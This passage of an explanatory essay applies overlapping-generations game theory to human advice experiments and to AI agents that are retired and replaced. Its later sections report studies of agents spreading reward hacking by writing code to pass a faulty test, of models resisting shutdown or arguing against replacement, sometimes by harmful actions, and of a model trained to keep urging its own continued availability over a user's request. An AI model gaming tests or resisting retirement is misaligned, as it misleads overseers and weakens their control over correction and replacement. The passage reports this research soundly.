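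The breakdowns came partly from the advice and partly from people who ignored it. When both players had just chosen 2, about one in ten row players told their successors to switch to 1, and all three of those successors did. Of the 27 successors told to stay with 2, eight switched. Overall, the convention of choosing 2 had a 63 percent chance of surviving from one generation to the next.

Players followed advice 69 percent of the time, though it often matched what they would have done anyway. In 62 cases the advice conflicted with the best choice given the player's own stated beliefs, and players still followed it 32 times. They stated those beliefs after reading the advice, so they could already have taken it into account. The adviser had played the game only once and so knew hardly anything that the successor didn't.

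Schotter and Sopher call this the "advice puzzle" and leave it unsolved. The players' beliefs suggest part of the answer. A row player should choose 1 if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the column player will do the same. Row players' beliefs met this threshold in about two thirds of generations, and column players' beliefs met the equivalent threshold for choice 2 in about four fifths. If everyone had acted on these beliefs, the two sides would usually have clashed. Advisers were more willing to give way. After both sides had held out for their favourites, 18 of 27 row players and 15 of 27 column players told their successors to yield.

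In this game, advice changed people's actions more clearly than their beliefs. Schotter and Sopher found no advice on how to punish someone for breaking a convention, and about 38 percent of the messages had no relevant content, such as "May the force be with you". Coordination doesn't require punishment, because following an established convention is already the best reply. In the transfer game, where cooperation depends on punishment, the experimenters had to supply the grim rule themselves.

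### Less trust and more trustworthiness

Participants in the same sessions also played a trust game, in which a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Schotter and Sopher (2006), in *Trust and trustworthiness in games*, found that with advice, senders passed on less and receivers returned more. The smaller transfers left pairs with less to share, because the experimenter multiplied only the money that was sent.

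They also found that trustworthiness led to trust, but could not establish that trust led to trustworthiness. Senders who received advice trusted less than those who didn't, even though the first finding suggests that generous receivers would win senders over in time. This is the clearest case in these experiments of advice working against a gain that both sides could have had.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 francs and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder in a single game should accept any positive amount, but *Creating Culture in the Lab*, a working paper on the experiment, points out that an offer can become customary if proposers believe it is the lowest that responders will accept and responders' behavior confirms this.

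Schotter and Sopher (2007), in *Advice and behavior in intergenerational ultimatum games*, found that advice helped a convention form. According to Schotter (2023), fairness rarely appeared in the messages as a reason for offers, but responders relied on it to justify rejections.

The payment scheme gives responders little reason to reject low offers for their successors' sake. Suppose a responder is offered 20 and expects the next responder to be offered 20 as well. Accepting earns the responder 20 plus half of the successor's 20, or 30. Rejecting earns nothing now, so it is more profitable only if it raises the next offer above 60. A responder who rejects 20 to establish an even split therefore loses money, and may need a reason other than money to recommend rejection.

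### Knowing what everyone else has heard

Advice to one person may be useless if success depends on the whole group. In a *minimum-effort game*, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Suppose each member chooses an effort of 1 or 7, pays 1 per unit of their own effort, and receives 2 per unit of the group's lowest effort. Each member gets 7 if all choose 7, and 1 if all choose 1. But a member who chooses 7 loses 5 if anyone else chooses 1.

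High effort is then worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will also choose 7 is at least one half. In a group of eight whose members choose independently, a player must be about 91 percent confident that each of the other seven will choose 7. Private advice to choose 7 doesn't provide that confidence, because the player doesn't know what advice the others received.

Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, compared advice that was private, "almost common" knowledge or common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Groups reached the efficient outcome when the advice was common knowledge.

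Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, tested the same idea in a public-account game like Duffy and Lafky's. Groups of five played ten rounds, and each member received 10 tokens per round. A contributed token again paid each member, including the giver, 0.4 of what a kept token paid its owner. Each member earned the equivalent of 20 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

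In the private treatment, players read only their own predecessor's advice. In another treatment, all five read the same sheet with the advice of all five predecessors. In the common-knowledge treatment, the experimenter also read that sheet aloud. The table gives average contributions as a share of tokens:

| Advice | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 63.3% | 35.5% |
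| Private | 47.8% | 67.8% | 24.1% |
| Shared sheet | 37.5% | 64.5% | 9.1% |
| Shared sheet, read aloud | 64.4% | 75% | 46.1% |

Only the advice that the experimenter read aloud worked significantly better than no advice. In those groups, 30 percent of players still contributed all their tokens in round 10, when nobody in the group could reward them for it. Average earnings were 82 percent of the maximum. In two other studies, in which players could punish one another, average earnings were between 57.5 and 68 percent of the maximum, partly because punishment is expensive.

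### How shared advice turned sour

At each location, every line started with advice from the same founding group, but the lines soon diverged. In the read-aloud groups, the average recommended opening contribution rose from 8.4 tokens in the first generation to 8.8 in the second and 9.3 in the third. Many players urged their successors to give all ten tokens in every round. In the groups that only read the sheet, the average recommendation fell from 7 tokens to 3, then rose to 3.4, while contributions fell from 38 percent to 31 and then 15. Nearly 40 percent of these players recommended giving nothing.

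That result is strange, because an adviser whose advice the whole group will read has a reason to urge everyone to contribute, whether or not the experimenter reads it aloud. The adviser receives half of one successor's earnings. A successor who alone gives an extra token loses 0.6, but if all five give one, each gains 1.

To isolate the effect of reading advice aloud, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave eight new groups identical advice and read it aloud to four of them. Those four contributed 64.5 percent on average, compared with 51.5 percent in the others. This gap of 13 percentage points is about half the 27-point gap in the main experiment. The rest of that gap presumably arose because the two kinds of groups left different advice and each generation built on what it received.

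The evidence that reading aloud has an effect is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0015 suggests. With four groups in each condition, a rank test that treats each group as one observation can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.03, even if every group in one condition contributes more than every group in the other. The reported test must have treated several observations from the same group as independent.

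Expectations probably explain much of the divergence. By Chaudhuri and colleagues' measure, 53 percent of players were conditional cooperators, who contributed about as much in the first round as they expected others to give. After reading the advice, players who expected more from the group also contributed more, most clearly in the read-aloud groups. Those groups were also the only ones where players who had given less than the group average significantly raised their contributions. In the other groups, players who had given more than average cut back.

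In this experiment, unlike in the battle-of-the-sexes game, advice seems to work through beliefs. But no group received a record of earlier contributions in place of advice, so the experiment can't show that advice changes beliefs more than a record would. The groups without advice also did at least as well as those with private advice or a shared sheet. Letting departing members brief newcomers doesn't guarantee cooperation, because disappointed players can pass their disappointment on to their successors.

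An organization could choose which messages newcomers see. *Breeding Cooperation* (2019) describes a public-goods experiment that shows later generations only the most cooperative advice, and compares this to the selective breeding of pigeons. Such a filter would have removed the recommendations to give nothing that spread through the shared-sheet groups. But it would also remove honest warnings, and newcomers might stop believing the messages if they found their colleagues less generous than they had been led to expect.

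## AI agents that are retired and replaced by newer versions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that can also act, for example by running code or buying things for its user. Developers replace these models often and announce some of the dates in advance. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active versions of the company's model, Claude. Versions come and go at different times, like the players in an overlapping-generations game:

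| Version | Date in its name | Retirement announced | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a version can have a known last period. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) also lists shutdown dates between 30 November and 11 December 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3.

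Whether a retirement date creates a last-period problem, however, depends on whose payoffs end on that date.

### Who is the player?

The player could be a single run of a model (one task or conversation from start to finish), a model version, a developer's whole series of models, or the person the agent acts for. In the staggered prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ann and Cara are two runs of the same version and each lasts ten periods. The developer retires the version after period 20, and the user stays until period 30. Players of the same kind fill the other seat, and each is replaced halfway through the career of a player in the first seat.

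If players are selfish and defect only in their last period, as in the earlier agreement, the results without discounting are:

| Player in both seats | Length of career | Ann in period 10 | Cara in period 20 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 10 | Defects | Defects | 1.8 |
| A model version | 20 | Cooperates | Defects | 1.9 |
| A user | 30 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1.93 |
| A developer's series | Unlimited | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |

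A user whose agent is replaced by a newer version is like a client who gets a new lawyer, because the user's interests continue. A developer that counts the payoffs of all its versions is like a permanent player, and a version that cares about its successors has dynastic preferences.

Retirement dates and the order of replacement are easy to check. Finding out whether an agent acts on any of these payoffs is much harder, so the experiments matter more than the choice of label.

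### What agents do in a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on a set of games. Some were ten-round cooperation games, including a prisoner's dilemma whose instructions stated the number of rounds.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated about 57 percent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9, then never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round.

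If Ann cooperated 57 percent of the time in period 10, Ben would get 0.71 on average by cooperating with her, instead of −1. Affonso suggests that some Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but they may simply not apply backward induction. Other experiments found the more familiar decline in cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds, and *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that it faded as the end approached.

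Successive versions from one developer can also behave very differently. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Size explains some of the variation, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Still, it is hard to treat a developer's series as one player with stable preferences, so after an upgrade Ben may face a partner that ignores an agreement its predecessor kept.

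### Generations of agents in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied communities in which new agents learned from survivors. Each community had 12 agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give to a partner it would never meet again, and the partner received twice that amount. The donor could see the partner's last donation and up to two earlier donations in a chain, such as the previous donation by the partner's recipient.

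After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, and the agents never knew how many rounds there would be.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation increased in three of five communities. In those three, first-generation donors gave at least 50 percent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Cooperation showed little lasting improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined in all five communities with GPT-4o. When donors could give up some of their own resources to reduce a partner's, the Claude communities became richer, while the Gemini communities punished so often that they became poorer.

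When donors saw only their partner's last donation, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This fits the transfer game, where Gita can't judge Finn's choice without knowing what Eva did.

Vallinder and Hughes interpret the change of generations in two ways. Users may be switching to agents that earn more, or developers may be replacing models and instructions that perform badly. In the first case, the user stays in the game after switching agents, so an agent's last period need not be the last period for any player.

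*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a donor game of fixed length. The agents didn't know about the last round, so they couldn't reason back from it. Even so, their generosity isn't evidence that they had found an equilibrium like Hammond's or Kandori's.

### Later experiments with newer models

The ranking of developers changed with newer models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a population of 12, copies of higher-scoring agents tended to replace the others until only one attitude was left. When all three attitudes started with equal numbers and agents made no mistakes, cooperation won most often in ten of twelve cases. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model,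 although GPT-4o had come last in the donor game.

Cooperation did less well when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one action in ten went wrong. Aggression took over in 52 to 77 percent of these runs, close to the 67 percent expected if success had no effect on which behavior spread.

Larger groups did worse still. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who chose among three models and told them to act either for the group or for themselves. Users tended to copy others who earned more. The table shows the resulting welfare, which runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best.

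| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing group-minded agents | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing group-minded agents | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Here the users are the players, and they never leave, so there is no last-period problem. Cooperation still fails, because in a large group the selfish agents earn more and other users copy them.

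Agents' conduct can change over generations even when no agent knows what is being rewarded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 agents solved arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their written instructions, had no memory and didn't know the market's rules. Reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in 25 rounds. When it charged for the length of answers instead, accuracy fell to 10 percent.

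Pilgrim and colleagues also removed agents at random as a control. Accuracy in the control rose to 67 percent, a change that was not statistically significant, but rewording alone may have caused some improvement. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control. They acknowledge that Claude's newcomers may have become more generous because Claude tends to write generous strategies, not because the community rewarded generosity.

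### What a successor inherits

A bad custom can spread quickly between agents that work side by side. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each session of a model as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Some agents cheated by writing code to pass it, although they had been told not to.

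In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after they saw a shared record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, and results for other models differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

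Warnings from an honest agent worked less well when the record showed that the system had accepted the earlier cheat. In that case, 82 percent of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 20 percent when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted it.

However, most of these agents were teammates, and only one experiment tested replacement. In it, one agent solved a problem and wrote notes, and then a fresh agent worked on a second problem with only those notes and an empty record. If the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, 39 percent of successors cheated, compared with 32 percent otherwise. When the same agent continued to the second problem, the figures were 70 and 32 percent.

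Replacing the agents in Vaid's experiment removed most of the earlier cheat's effect, whereas exaggerated estimates survived several replacements in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with people. But Vaid's new agents had no teammates to imitate and couldn't see the earlier cheat. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it stayed in a shared memory.

An operator can copy a retiring agent's entire memory to its successor. Cara would then know everything Ann had seen, and the limits on information that undermine cooperation in Bhaskar's model would disappear. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models, and all of them lost knowledge when a successor received only a short note from its predecessor. A chain of eight agents did only about as well as a single agent after four rounds of experience. Most of the loss disappeared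 when an agent that could read the full record wrote the note.

More memory can reduce cooperation, though. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), some models cooperate most when they can see no more than about five past rounds. With a longer history, they seem to take longer to trust a partner again.

Copying Ann's memory also doesn't solve her last-period problem. It gives Ben a reason to cooperate in period 10, but not Ann.

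### Models that face their own replacement

The theory assumes that players leave on time. Several experiments test whether AI models would accept being retired, usually by telling a model in a fictional setting that its operators plan to shut it down or replace it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews such tests. Some models interfered with the process and others almost always complied, depending on the model and its instructions. The tests show that models can resist, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

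*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gentler method, asking models in the role of a deployed system whether they should be replaced. The questions vary, so that "yes" sometimes means replacing the system and sometimes keeping it.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially when its successor did not share its values. The model strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option.

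If this behaviour reflects a real concern about successors, it resembles dynastic preferences. These can keep a departing player cooperative, but they can also give a model a reason to stay if it objects to its successor. The second effect doesn't arise in the theory because players have no choice about leaving.

The models may not have such preferences at all. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preserving language in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most. It attributes this language to the models imitating how people talk about survival. Even if imitation explains what the models say, an agent that imitates a person resisting dismissal could still cause harm.

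In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that older Claude models strongly object to their retirement, while newer ones object much less. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler explanation is training, since Anthropic says it has responded partly by training models to view retirement more positively.

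### What Anthropic promises retired models

In the same commitments, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them would let the company run a retired model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they have about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

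In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to a particular model, and Anthropic introduced both.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a place to publish essays, because the model had expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company does not promise to do the same for every model, and it calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn what models prefer.

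Anthropic's promise to preserve a model's weights doesn't depend on how the model has behaved, so unlike a terminal bonus, it gives a departing model no extra reason to cooperate. The company's commitments might make models less likely to resist retirement by giving them less to lose. Anthropic names this as one of its aims but reports no test of whether it works.

### Training in place of incentives

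Developers can also train a model to behave in a certain way, whatever its incentives. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, such a model played a university help-desk assistant while the university was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the assistant remain available during the move.

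If training can make a model argue for its own survival, training can probably also make a model cooperate until it leaves. Ann would then cooperate in period 10 without receiving a bonus or caring about Cara.

Cooperation would then depend on whether the developer wants each new version to behave this way and can train it to do so. Affonso's results show how much behavior can change from one version to the next. Developers may also have a commercial reason to offer less cooperative agents if users choose the agents that earn the most, as users did in the simulation by Willis and colleagues.
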